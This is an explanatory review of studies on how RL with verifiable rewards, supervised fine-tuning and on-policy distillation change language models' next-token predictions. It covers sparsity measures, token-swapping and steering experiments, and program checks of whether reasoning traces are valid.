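*Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR models trained from it, on traces the RL models wrote for AIME 2024. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that relaxes a limit on updates and drops the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with stricter constraints. The JS divergence between the base and RL models' next-token distributions was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Accuracy rose from 8% to 45% with DAPO and to 26% with SimpleRL.

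"Sparse" is relative to the length of the trace. In a 3,000-token trace, 17% of positions is 510 tokens and 2% is 60.

The figures also depend on how the team calculated divergence. It first restricted both models to the tokens that top-p sampling would allow, with $p = 0.7$. Position 3 in the example then scores zero, because only "So" remains for either model. Position 1 scores the maximum of 0.69, because only "So" remains for the base model and only "Wait" for the trained model. The restriction could therefore exaggerate both the sparsity and the size of the remaining changes. The team repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, and the changes were still sparse.

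The pattern also held on AIME 2025, for three other base models from 7 to 24 billion parameters, and for a model trained for nearly twice as many steps as another in the study. But not every form of RLVR makes such sparse changes. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied the same measure to 30 problems that the base model solved at most twice in eight attempts. GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions, while RLRT, a variant meant to encourage exploration, changed predictions at far more positions.

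Sparsity may seem odd, given that GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a response. Part of the explanation is probably how a language model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Shao and colleagues show that for on-policy distillation the total size of the gradient on the logits at one position is

$$2\,\big|\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)\big|\,\big(1 - \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)\big).$$

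The same algebra applies to GRPO, with the advantage in place of the log-probability gap. An advantage of 1.73 gives a gradient of about 2.4 if the written token had probability 0.3, but only 0.035 if it had probability 0.99. Most tokens in a trace are close to certain, so most get almost no gradient. This can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO also reverses some confident predictions.

### Position, entropy and clipping

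Average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The Qwen Pilot Team links the early peak to the choice of approach and the late rise to answer format and stopping, both of which can change a score without better reasoning. Traces differ widely, and large changes appear sporadically from beginning to end of a single trace, so the average curve does not reliably show where any one trace will differ.

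The models were confident at most positions with little divergence, although some of these positions had high entropy. Under SimpleRL, positions with a JS divergence above 0.1 were mainly ones where the base model was already unsure. Under DAPO, positions above that threshold covered a wide range of entropy, including some where the base model had been nearly certain. A researcher who looked only at high-entropy tokens would therefore catch most of what SimpleRL changed but miss part of what DAPO changed.

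The two recipes differ in several ways, including their training data, but a more controlled comparison points to one setting, the upper clip. GRPO and DAPO divide a token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled the response. In a response with a positive advantage, training stops raising the token's probability once this ratio passes $1 + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at 1% stops at 1.2%, and with DAPO's 0.28 it stops at 1.28%. A token that starts at 90% can't reach either limit, since its probability can't exceed 100%. The upper clip therefore mainly restrains tokens that were initially unlikely, and the effect builds up over many updates.

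The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO at both settings. The stricter clip changed predictions at fewer positions, but its largest changes were larger. It concentrated the changes where the base model was uncertain and left the trained model with lower entropy. The looser clip changed more of the confident predictions and more often promoted tokens that the base model had given very low probability.

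### Reranked tokens and new ones

At positions with JS divergence above 0.1, training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model, rather than promoting tokens the base model would hardly ever write. The RL model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

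This supports the view that RLVR mostly selects among existing options, but the top-three figure is weaker evidence than it seems. About 30% of the RL models' top tokens at these positions were already the base model's first choice. Excluding those, the new top token was the base model's second or third choice in about 71% of cases under DAPO and 86% under SimpleRL. Two separately released models can overlap nearly as much. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B with a related 4-billion-parameter model. Where their top choices differed and the smaller model had not sampled the larger one's top token, that token was the smaller model's second or third choice 63% of the time. The conditions of the two comparisons differ, but much of the overlap probably arises because only a few tokens make sense at most points in a solution.

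The rare promotions may also matter out of proportion to their number. In a trace with 300 changed positions, 5% is 15 tokens, and one of them could start an approach that the base model almost never tries. The Qwen Pilot Team allows for this possibility and notes that such promotions are more common in the stronger model.

### Broader changes under SFT

For comparison, *Sparse but Critical* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five epochs on 42,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. SFT changed many more positions than DAPO and raised divergence throughout the response, although divergence was still highest at the start. At the changed positions, the SFT model's top tokens were outside the base model's top three more often than DAPO's, and more of them had a low probability under the base model.

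Chen, Yu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their vision-language models. After SFT, the largest KL divergences were at the beginnings of sentences and on words such as "first", "because" and "wait". The RL model's predictions stayed close to the original model's. Their token-level evidence comes from example responses, not a count over a benchmark.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the SFT objective. In both, the SFT model learned to write long traces in a style taken from another source, while the RL model learned from its own responses. Imitating an unfamiliar style requires changing many next-token predictions, whatever the loss function. SFT on the base model's own correct responses would be a fairer test of the objective, because the base model already assigns high probability to most of the tokens in them.

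The choice of traces adds to the difference because the base model has to predict the SFT model's responses, which are in DeepSeek-R1's style and unlike what it would usually write itself. The Qwen Pilot Team acknowledges that this may make the base model look more uncertain at the changed positions.

Weight changes support the same conclusion. With equal data and training steps, SFT moved the weights 2.4 times as far as RL did in Qwen2.5-32B and 7 times as far in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, relative to the size of the weights. For on-policy distillation, *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) finds sparse weight changes even though the teacher corrects every token. Weight changes are only indirect evidence about predictions, because a small change to a few weights can alter many tokens.

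### Changes under on-policy distillation

Li and colleagues tracked how a student's top tokens change during on-policy distillation. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Before training, the student wrote four responses to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The two models had different top tokens at 13.9% of the 5.24 million positions, which Li and colleagues call forks. They then scored the same text with each checkpoint:

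| Training step | Accuracy | Forks where the student now has the teacher's top token | Forks where it has a third token | New forks, relative to the original number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 47.1% | 29.7% | 15.3% | 12.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 35.5% | 15.9% | 12.9% |

These shares imply that the student's top token changed at about 9% of all positions. It came to match the teacher's at over a third of the forks, but new disagreements appeared elsewhere, so total disagreement fell only from 13.9% to about 10.8% of positions. Most of the accuracy gain came early. Between steps 16 and 256, the share of resolved forks more than doubled, while accuracy rose by less than 5 points.

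The loss function accounts for some of what the student failed to learn. To save computation, Li and colleagues calculated the loss only over the student's 16 most probable tokens, so training did not directly raise the probability of a teacher's choice outside those 16. The student adopted the teacher's choice at 14.6% of the forks where it fell outside the 16, compared with 37.0% of the other forks.

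How training changes the student's predictions also depends on the teacher. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, distilled the same 1.5-billion-parameter student from three teachers. With two of them, words that steer the reasoning, such as "Wait", "So" and "Hmm", were 4–7 times over-represented among the 5% of positions where the student's predictions changed most. With the third, a larger model from the student's own family, the predictions barely changed.

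The available measurements do not allow an exact ranking of the recipes:

| Recipe and source | Starting model | Traces scored | What counts as a change | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR with SimpleRL, *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B | RL model's | JS divergence not near zero | Under 2% |
| RLVR with DAPO, *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B | RL model's | JS divergence not near zero | Under 17% |
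| SFT, *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT model's | JS divergence not near zero | More than DAPO |
| On-policy distillation, Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Trained student's | Written token's probability changed by a factor above 2.7 | 8.5% |
| On-policy distillation, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Untrained student's | Different top token | About 9% |

On-policy distillation looks closer to RLVR than to SFT, as we would expect if the main factor is whether the model trains on its own text. But the distillation studies use much smaller models and define a changed prediction differently. Settling this would require training the same base model with each of the three recipes and comparing the results on the same questions with the same measure.

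JS divergence is also a poor guide to which tokens get the largest gradients in distillation. Shao and colleagues ranked tokens in the final student's responses by three statistics and added up the gradient sizes of the top 5% under each ranking. The top tokens by the gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities accounted for 54% of the total gradient size, compared with 28% for JS divergence and 24% for entropy. The gap is a factor in the gradient formula, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. It also shows whether matching the teacher would make a token more or less likely, which JS divergence does not.

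### Changes beneath an unchanged top token

Counting changes in the top token misses cases like position 2 in the invented example, where "So" remains the most likely token but its probability falls from 97% to 60%. About 30% of the high-divergence positions in the RLVR comparison kept the same top token.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in some of the distillation runs. Li and colleagues also trained two other Qwen pairs, a Llama pair and a Gemma pair on mathematics, and ran the main pair again on instruction following. In the Llama, Gemma and instruction runs, the students adopted the teacher's top token at 22%, 33% and 15% of the original forks, but accuracy did not rise to match. On a 200-problem subset, the Llama student's accuracy fell from 3.6% at step 16 to 1.6% at the end. Accuracy in the instruction run fell from 67.4% to 65.5%. The Gemma result is less clear, because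 Li and colleagues describe its final accuracy as close to its early level, but it rose from 26.8% to 32.0% on the same 200-problem subset.

They then looked only at positions where student and teacher agreed on the top token before training and still agreed after it. A count of forks would record no change at any of these positions:

| Teacher → student | Accuracy | Student's entropy, before → after | Student's probability for the shared top token |
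|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B → 1.7B, mathematics | Improved | 0.119 → 0.105 | 96.1% → 96.8% |
| Qwen 4B → 0.6B, mathematics | Improved | 0.162 → 0.101 | 95.0% → 97.2% |
| Qwen 8B → 4B, mathematics | Improved | 0.028 → 0.100 | 99.3% → 98.2% |
| Llama 3B → 1B, mathematics | No matching gain | 0.112 → 0.251 | 97.0% → 94.8% |
| Gemma 12B → 4B, mathematics | No matching gain | 0.097 → 0.230 | 96.8% → 93.2% |
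| Qwen 4B → 1.7B, instructions | No matching gain | 0.082 → 0.279 | 97.4% → 93.2% |

A drop of a few percentage points in the top token's probability adds up over a long trace. With unrestricted sampling, the Gemma student would sample a token other than the shared top token about 32 times per 1,000 such positions before training and 68 times after it, and each of these departures could introduce an error.

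Li and colleagues suspect that these students learned useful corrections but became less stable elsewhere. That fits the three runs without matching gains, but the researchers haven't shown that the added entropy caused the poor results. The accuracy tests used a lower temperature and cut off the least likely tokens, which would have prevented many of the extra departures. The 8-to-4-billion-parameter Qwen pair is a counterexample because its accuracy improved even though its entropy also rose. Most of that improvement, however, came while entropy was falling from a mid-training peak. Another possibility is that the students agreed with the teacher on the old traces but not on the different ones they wrote after training. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on those new traces, but not agreement.

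### Large changes and important ones

Training can change the prediction of a word in one context and not in another, so a list of the most-changed words can mislead. In the DAPO comparison, "the" was one of the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, largely because it is so common, but divergence was low at the vast majority of its occurrences. Predictions of numbers and mathematical operators were mostly stable, probably because the preceding line of a calculation often determines them.

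A high divergence also doesn't show that a token affects the answer. Training might shift a model from "So" to "Thus" and produce a JS divergence near the maximum without affecting the mathematics that follows. A much smaller shift in the choice between two equations could determine whether the solution is correct. Small changes can also accumulate, because the divergence between whole responses is a sum over positions, and 2,500 positions at 0.001 nats each contribute as much as five positions at 0.5. Identifying which changes produce the gain in accuracy requires an intervention, such as swapping tokens between the two models and letting the trace continue.

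## Which changed tokens produce the accuracy gain

A word can become more common after training without causing the accuracy gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per response before RL and 5.7 times after. When they used a rule to make the base model write "Wait" at the kind of position where it and the RL-trained model often disagreed, the base model's accuracy on AIME fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

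To find out which tokens produce the accuracy gain, researchers change tokens while a model is writing, let it continue from the altered text, and measure the accuracy. Comparing predictions cannot identify these tokens.

### Swapping tokens between two models

The method in *Sparse but Critical* is called cross-sampling. One model writes the response and a second model, the donor, supplies some of the tokens:

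1. Both models compute their next-token probabilities for the text so far.
2. If the JS divergence between them is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the software draws the next token from the donor's probabilities. Otherwise it draws from the writer's.
3. The new token joins the text that both models read, and the process repeats.
4. After a set number of swaps, the writer finishes the response alone.

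With the base model as writer and the RL model as donor, this tests whether the RL model's choices are enough to raise accuracy. Reversing the roles tests whether the RL model's accuracy depends on those choices. For Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, the results were:

| Writer | Donor | Tokens changed per response | Share of response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
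| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

Replacing about 38 of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's raised its accuracy to SimpleRL's level, and replacing about 29 of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's removed SimpleRL's whole advantage. DAPO's larger gain took more swaps to reproduce or remove.

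These counts exclude swaps in which the donor's token matched the writer's. With those swaps included, the four totals are 75, 51, 410 and 258. The counts also depend on the threshold, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 across the four runs, so they allow only a rough comparison of the two recipes.

Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the number of swaps grew, and the first few swaps already had a measurable effect. The gain therefore doesn't depend on a single token that all responses share.

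The reverse direction gives weaker evidence than the forward one, because many kinds of interference can make a model worse. But the base model's tokens were mostly sensible, and a human reader would often consider them interchangeable with the ones they replaced. So the RL model's success seems to depend partly on wording that doesn't change the mathematics.

### Recovery that the method guarantees

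If the threshold were zero and the number of swaps unlimited, the donor would supply the token wherever the two models differed at all. The mixed responses would then have exactly the donor's distribution, and so the donor's accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* works out what happens above zero, for a version of the rule that uses KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}} \parallel P_{\text{donor}}) = \bar\kappa\, N \leq \varepsilon N.$$

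Here $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{donor}}$ are distributions over whole responses, $N$ is the average number of tokens per response that the writer chooses, and $\bar\kappa$ is the average divergence at those positions. With 950 such tokens and an average divergence of 0.0005 nats, the total is about 0.5 nats, so the mixed responses are statistically close to the donor's. The threshold of 0.03 nats per token would guarantee little on its own, because it allows a total of up to 28.5 nats.

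We should therefore expect high recovery whenever the models barely differ at the remaining positions. It would also happen with an SFT model as the donor. The number of swaps needed differs between recipes and mostly reflects how sparse the changes in prediction were.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had a base model write its most probable token at each step, but substituted the RL model's top token wherever the two differed. This produces the same text the RL model would write if it always chose its top token. They report that the result exactly matched the RL model's MATH-500 accuracy for all four pairs of models, and they credit the entire gain to the 1–4% of tokens they replaced. The exact match isn't evidence for this, because the method would produce it whichever tokens mattered.

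Their other tests are more informative. In one, they replaced the base model's token with a random choice from its 20 most probable, and accuracy was no better than the base model's. This control is easy to beat, since most of those 20 tokens are poor choices. In another, they used the RL model's top token only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2. This test could have failed, because it ignores every disagreement where the base model was confident. Accuracy matched one RL model's exactly, came close to a second's, and was clearly better than the base model's in the other two pairs. The disagreements that affect accuracy therefore seem to be mostly those where the base model was unsure.

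### RL-Replace and the recovery rate

Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations of the RL gain on the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They had trained the RL version with GRPO. Each model generated 16 responses per problem, each of up to 8,192 tokens.

The main intervention, RL-Replace, compares the base and RL models' most probable tokens at each step, without a threshold. If the tokens differ, it uses the RL model's. Otherwise, it samples from the base model, which may draw a token other than their shared top choice, so the output need not match the RL model's.

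They measure each intervention by its recovery rate, the share of the RL gain that it reproduces:

$$R = \frac{\text{pass@1(intervention)} - \text{pass@1(base)}}{\text{pass@1(RL)} - \text{pass@1(base)}}.$$

RL-Replace scored 18.44%, so its recovery rate is $(18.44 - 10.00)/(19.32 - 10.00)$, or 90.5%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. It took about 4% of its tokens from the RL model. The table applies the same formula to the other interventions:

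| Intervention on the base model | pass@1 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 0% |
| Force "Wait" by rule | 4.48% | −59% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL-Replace | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model, for comparison | 19.32% | 100% |

The RL model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and RL-Replace began all 1,920 of its responses with "Alright". Forcing that word alone recovered about a third of the gain, and the later replacements added another 5.2 points.

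Some of those 5.2 points could come simply from RL-Replace no longer sampling at random where the models disagree. The fourth row shows the result of a control that uses the base model's top token at those positions. This added only 1.5 points beyond the opening, so most of the later benefit depends on which tokens the RL model chooses. The base model's top token is a much better control than a random token because it is usually a reasonable choice.

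A recovery rate is a ratio of two noisy differences, so small gaps between rates mean little. Repeated runs of the same base model scored from 8.2% to 10.3%, and a two-point change in an intervention's score changes its recovery rate by about 21 points. Forcing "Alright, I" instead of "Alright" lowered accuracy to 11.6%, but the drop may be noise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL merely raises the probability of responses that were already likely under the base model. They used power sampling, which aims to draw whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. It recovered 18% of the RL gain on MATH-500 but brought no consistent improvement on AIME, where more responses ended in repetition or without an answer.

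### The borrowed tokens

To see what the RL model contributed, Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct RL-Replace responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. These responses contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text, or about 240 per response. Ordinary changes of wording, such as "maybe" for "perhaps", made up 75% of the replacements. Opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only 2%.

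One of these responses shows how replacing a single token can matter. The problem asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives one family of 67 solutions and another of 51. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The response had just added the two numbers to get 118, and the base model's top token would have started a new section. The RL model replaced that token with "Wait". The text that followed, most of it written by the base model, checked for overlap and corrected the total.

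The same word, "Wait", did not help on the AIME question about a rhombus on a hyperbola. It introduced a justified doubt about whether the diagonals had to lie along the axes, but the response still assumed they did and gave a wrong answer.

These examples suggest why rules for inserting "Wait" failed. The rule that lowered accuracy to 4.5% fired whenever the base model started a new section right after a formula, whether or not anything needed checking. Another rule wrote "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. In 282 responses, this rule fired at least six times each, and all 282 were wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed rules, so a learned rule might do better.

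Knowing which token to write is probably harder than finding the right position for it. The base model's own entropy was a very good predictor of where the two models' probabilities differed most.

### When the opening is enough

In other models, the first few tokens account for much more of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) fixed the first two tokens of the response and let the base model write the rest. Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from 42% to 78% on MATH-500 when its response opened with a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Its RL-trained version scored 75%. Opening with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, about the same as its RL-trained version.

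Wang and colleagues chose these openings without looking at correct answers. They took 20 openings that the base model was fairly likely to write, sampled 16 responses after each one, and picked the opening whose responses agreed most on the final answer. RL made the same openings more common. Olmo's probability of starting with the "Okay" opening rose from 14% to 65% after RL, and the base and RL models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens.

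Response length alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, although the openings also made responses longer. Some other openings produced responses twice as long as "Okay" did but still scored below the unaided base model. When Wang and colleagues cut off all responses at the same length, "Okay" was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

The opening word's effect comes from the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in one stage of Olmo's training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for that stage and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. Starting the retrained model's responses with "Chicken" gave 37% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited data. In one case, the model trained on unedited data invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The opening word apparently indicates what kind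 of document to continue. If the base model often continues the wrong kind, one word can raise its score a lot without improving any step of its reasoning.

It isn't clear why the opening recovered all of the gain in these models but only 35% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Question difficulty can't be the whole reason, because Qwen3-14B also reached its RL version's level on AIME 2024. Qwen3-14B's RL version was trained for 300 steps on MATH, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a checkpoint from step 460 of training on different problems. Their checkpoint may therefore have learned more that an opening cannot supply. The token limits also differed, at about 32,000 and 8,000.

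### Choosing tokens by the direction of change

Divergence measures how far two predictions differ but not which token training made more likely. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, therefore used a signed measure for the token $y_t$ that the base model has just sampled:

$$\Delta \log p = \log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

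A large negative value means that training made this token much less likely. When the value falls below a threshold, the software discards the token and draws another from the RL model. On AIME 2024, replacing about 10% of tokens this way was enough to reach the RL models' accuracy. Choosing positions by divergence required more replacements to reach the same accuracy, and choosing by entropy required still more. Replacing tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly.

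The directional rule's smaller number of replacements doesn't prove that it is better at finding the important positions. Suppose the base model gives "So" 80% and "Wait" 20%, while the RL model gives them 25% and 75%. A divergence rule draws from the RL model every time. The directional rule redraws only when the base model has sampled "So", for which $\Delta \log p$ is −1.16. This saves a fifth of the replacements by skipping the unnecessary ones, where the base model has already sampled "Wait". It also raises the final probability of "Wait" to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75$, or 80%, which is slightly higher than the RL model's 75%.

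Huang and colleagues also amplified the changes RL had made to the token probabilities. They multiplied the RL model's probability for each token by $(\pi_{\text{RL}}/\pi_{\text{base}})^{\gamma}$ and rescaled the results to sum to one. With $\gamma = 0.1$, applied at 5% of positions, the score of a 32-billion-parameter DAPO model on AIME 2024 rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Recovering the RL model's own score follows from the method, but exceeding it does not. However, the 2.8-point gain amounts to less than one question out of 30.

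### A small number of tokens with a large effect

Sparse borrowing shows that a base model can write most of a successful solution if another model makes some of the choices. This supports the view that RL builds heavily on what the base model can already do, but it does not show that the base model could make those choices itself or that they are easy.

Each token taken from the RL model changes everything the base model generates afterwards. The base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens on their own and 6,217 with RL-Replace, only slightly below the RL model's 6,504. So although the base model generated 96% of the tokens, it would not have generated most of them without the other 4%.

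For example, if a problem requires 20 correct choices and the base model makes each one correctly 90% of the time, it solves the problem with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. If a donor makes either half of the choices perfectly, the chance rises to 35%, which is a recovery rate of 26%. The two halves' recovery rates add up to only 52%, but if the donor makes all 20 choices, recovery is 100%. Recovery rates can also add up to more than 100%, because two different openings might each start the model reasoning and each recover the whole gain. So we can't conclude from the 35% for "Alright" that the opening causes 35% of the RL gain and the later tokens cause the rest.

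These experiments also do not identify which of the roughly 240 replacements in a response mattered. Many were probably irrelevant, but RL-Replace makes them all together. Restoring one replacement at a time to the base model's choice, and sampling many continuations after each, would show much more precisely which ones mattered, but it would take much more compute.

Tokens taken from the RL model can also contain the result of a calculation. Numbers made up 2.2% of the replacements in the 38 successful responses, or about five per response. In one geometry problem, the RL model's token changed a length from 0 to 6. An AIME answer has at most three digits, so a few of these numbers could in principle contain the solution. The replacement is sparse only in the number of tokens changed, because the RL model still has to evaluate every position, including the 96% where its choice goes unused.

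This drawback matters for RL-Replace's most striking result. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the 120 AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL model is statistically clear (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model is not.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the RL model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest. This matched RL-Replace at pass@1 but solved only 61.5% of problems with 256 attempts, so mixing tokens within a response preserved more variety than mixing whole responses. This bears on the dispute over pass@k because it suggests that a method can keep the RL model's choices without its loss of variety. But RL-Replace runs two models for every token, so with the same compute the RL model alone could make roughly 512 attempts. The published results don't include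 its score at that number.

### Steering internal activations

One way to stop the donor from passing on numbers is to let it influence the base model's internal state instead of its text. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) does this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to the values a model computes internally.

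They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories by the model's internal activity while writing them. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. The base model then wrote without a vector as long as both models predicted the same next token. When the predictions differed, the software identified the category from the reasoning model's activity and added the matching vector to the base model, which then wrote the token itself.

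They tested four models trained by RL alone and four distilled by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, using GSM8K, MATH-500 and another set of MATH problems. Steering recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model for the RL models. For the distilled ones, Venhoff and colleagues give an average of 11%, although their results on the three tests average about 8%. The contrast also holds for two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, shown here on MATH-500:

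| Reasoning model | Base | Base with steering | Reasoning model's score | Recovery rate | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RL) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B (SFT) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |

They also tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect on two of the RL models. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both. A randomly chosen category recovered only 20–28%, and random vectors of the same size left the models worse than their base models.

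Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. The experiment gives good support to the claim about RL, because a handful of vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems. But the reasoning model still determines when to steer and in which direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could do as well without it.

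The claim about distillation is less certain. Low recovery could mean the distilled models learned new methods, but it could also mean 5 to 15 vectors are too few to reproduce a writing style the base model rarely uses. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the way they trained the vectors may explain the low recovery. Recovery was higher for the larger distilled models, which they attribute to larger base models already having more of the teacher's methods.

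## Whether the written steps are correct

Swapping tokens or steering activations can raise accuracy, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the resulting trace is valid. A trace is valid if its written steps correctly derive the answer. Validity depends only on the text, so a model may compute something useful internally while writing an invalid trace, or write a valid trace without relying on it.

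Reasoning traces for hard problems often contain errors even when the final answer is right. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) reports that in ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, up to 51.8% of the solutions that reached the correct answer to olympiad-level problems contained errors.

A program can check the steps if the structure of the problem is known and the trace follows a fixed format. It applies the same rules to every trace, but researchers have mostly used such programs on small models and artificial problems. Otherwise, a person or another language model has to judge the steps, and these judges can read any text but make mistakes.

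### Checking steps with a program

iGSM is a generator of artificial grade-school mathematics problems. It stores a complete record of which quantities depend on which, so a program can compare each step of a trace with that record. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give an example, reworded here:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
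- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. A salt marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee then has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which reduces to 14. The number of walruses doesn't affect the answer.

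The program accepts a trace if it passes four checks:

1. Every step uses only quantities that the trace has already defined.
2. Every step uses exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

A step that says 21 × 16 = 15 fails the arithmetic check. A step that adds the number of ilea to the number of manatees, instead of to the number of salivary glands, fails the input check even though there are 21 of each. The program does not check how a step combines its inputs, so a trace that multiplies the right quantities in the wrong pairs can pass and still give a wrong answer.

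Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels beyond the training range:

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid trace | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
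| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

The model had never seen an invalid trace in training, yet 750 of its 2,376 correct answers on the hardest problems came with one. Of these, 352 did not parse, sometimes because of a single undefined symbol. None had an arithmetic error. Another 384 parsed and had correct arithmetic but did not match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

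Despite these mistakes, the answers were still correct, mostly by coincidence. In 234 traces the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or led to the same result, and in 119 the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common in iGSM because there are only 23 possible values and any product involving zero is zero. With ordinary numbers, many of the same slips would have produced wrong answers, so the 31.6% is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere. But slips probably also become more common in other settings when problems are harder than the training set, and accuracy probably also misses the slips that don't change the answer.

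The share of correct answers with valid traces varied less between training runs than accuracy did. In a second run of the same recipe, the model answered only 47.3% of the hardest problems correctly, but 68% of those correct answers had valid traces, the same share as in the first run. Doubling the number of training steps raised that share only to 71%.

### Training on shuffled and swapped traces

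Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on the same kind of problems with damaged traces. For some models, they shuffled the tokens in each trace's opening sentences. The mildest version shuffled the first 10% of sentences, which came to about 21% of the tokens because the shuffling always covered whole sentences. For another model, they paired each problem and its correct answer with a trace from an unrelated problem.

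| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

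None of the traces from the shuffled or swapped models passed the checks. Even so, the mildest shuffling had no clear effect on accuracy. The 2-point difference on the hardest problems is much smaller than the 10-point difference between two runs on valid traces.

The shuffled text still contained useful numbers. In one correct solution from the 30% model, the readable steps used the values 13 and 22 from the jumbled opening, and both were right. The program rejects such a trace because the opening does not parse, even if every later step is correct. Zero validity is therefore a direct result of the training data, but someone comparing only accuracy would have missed that part of every trace had become unreadable.

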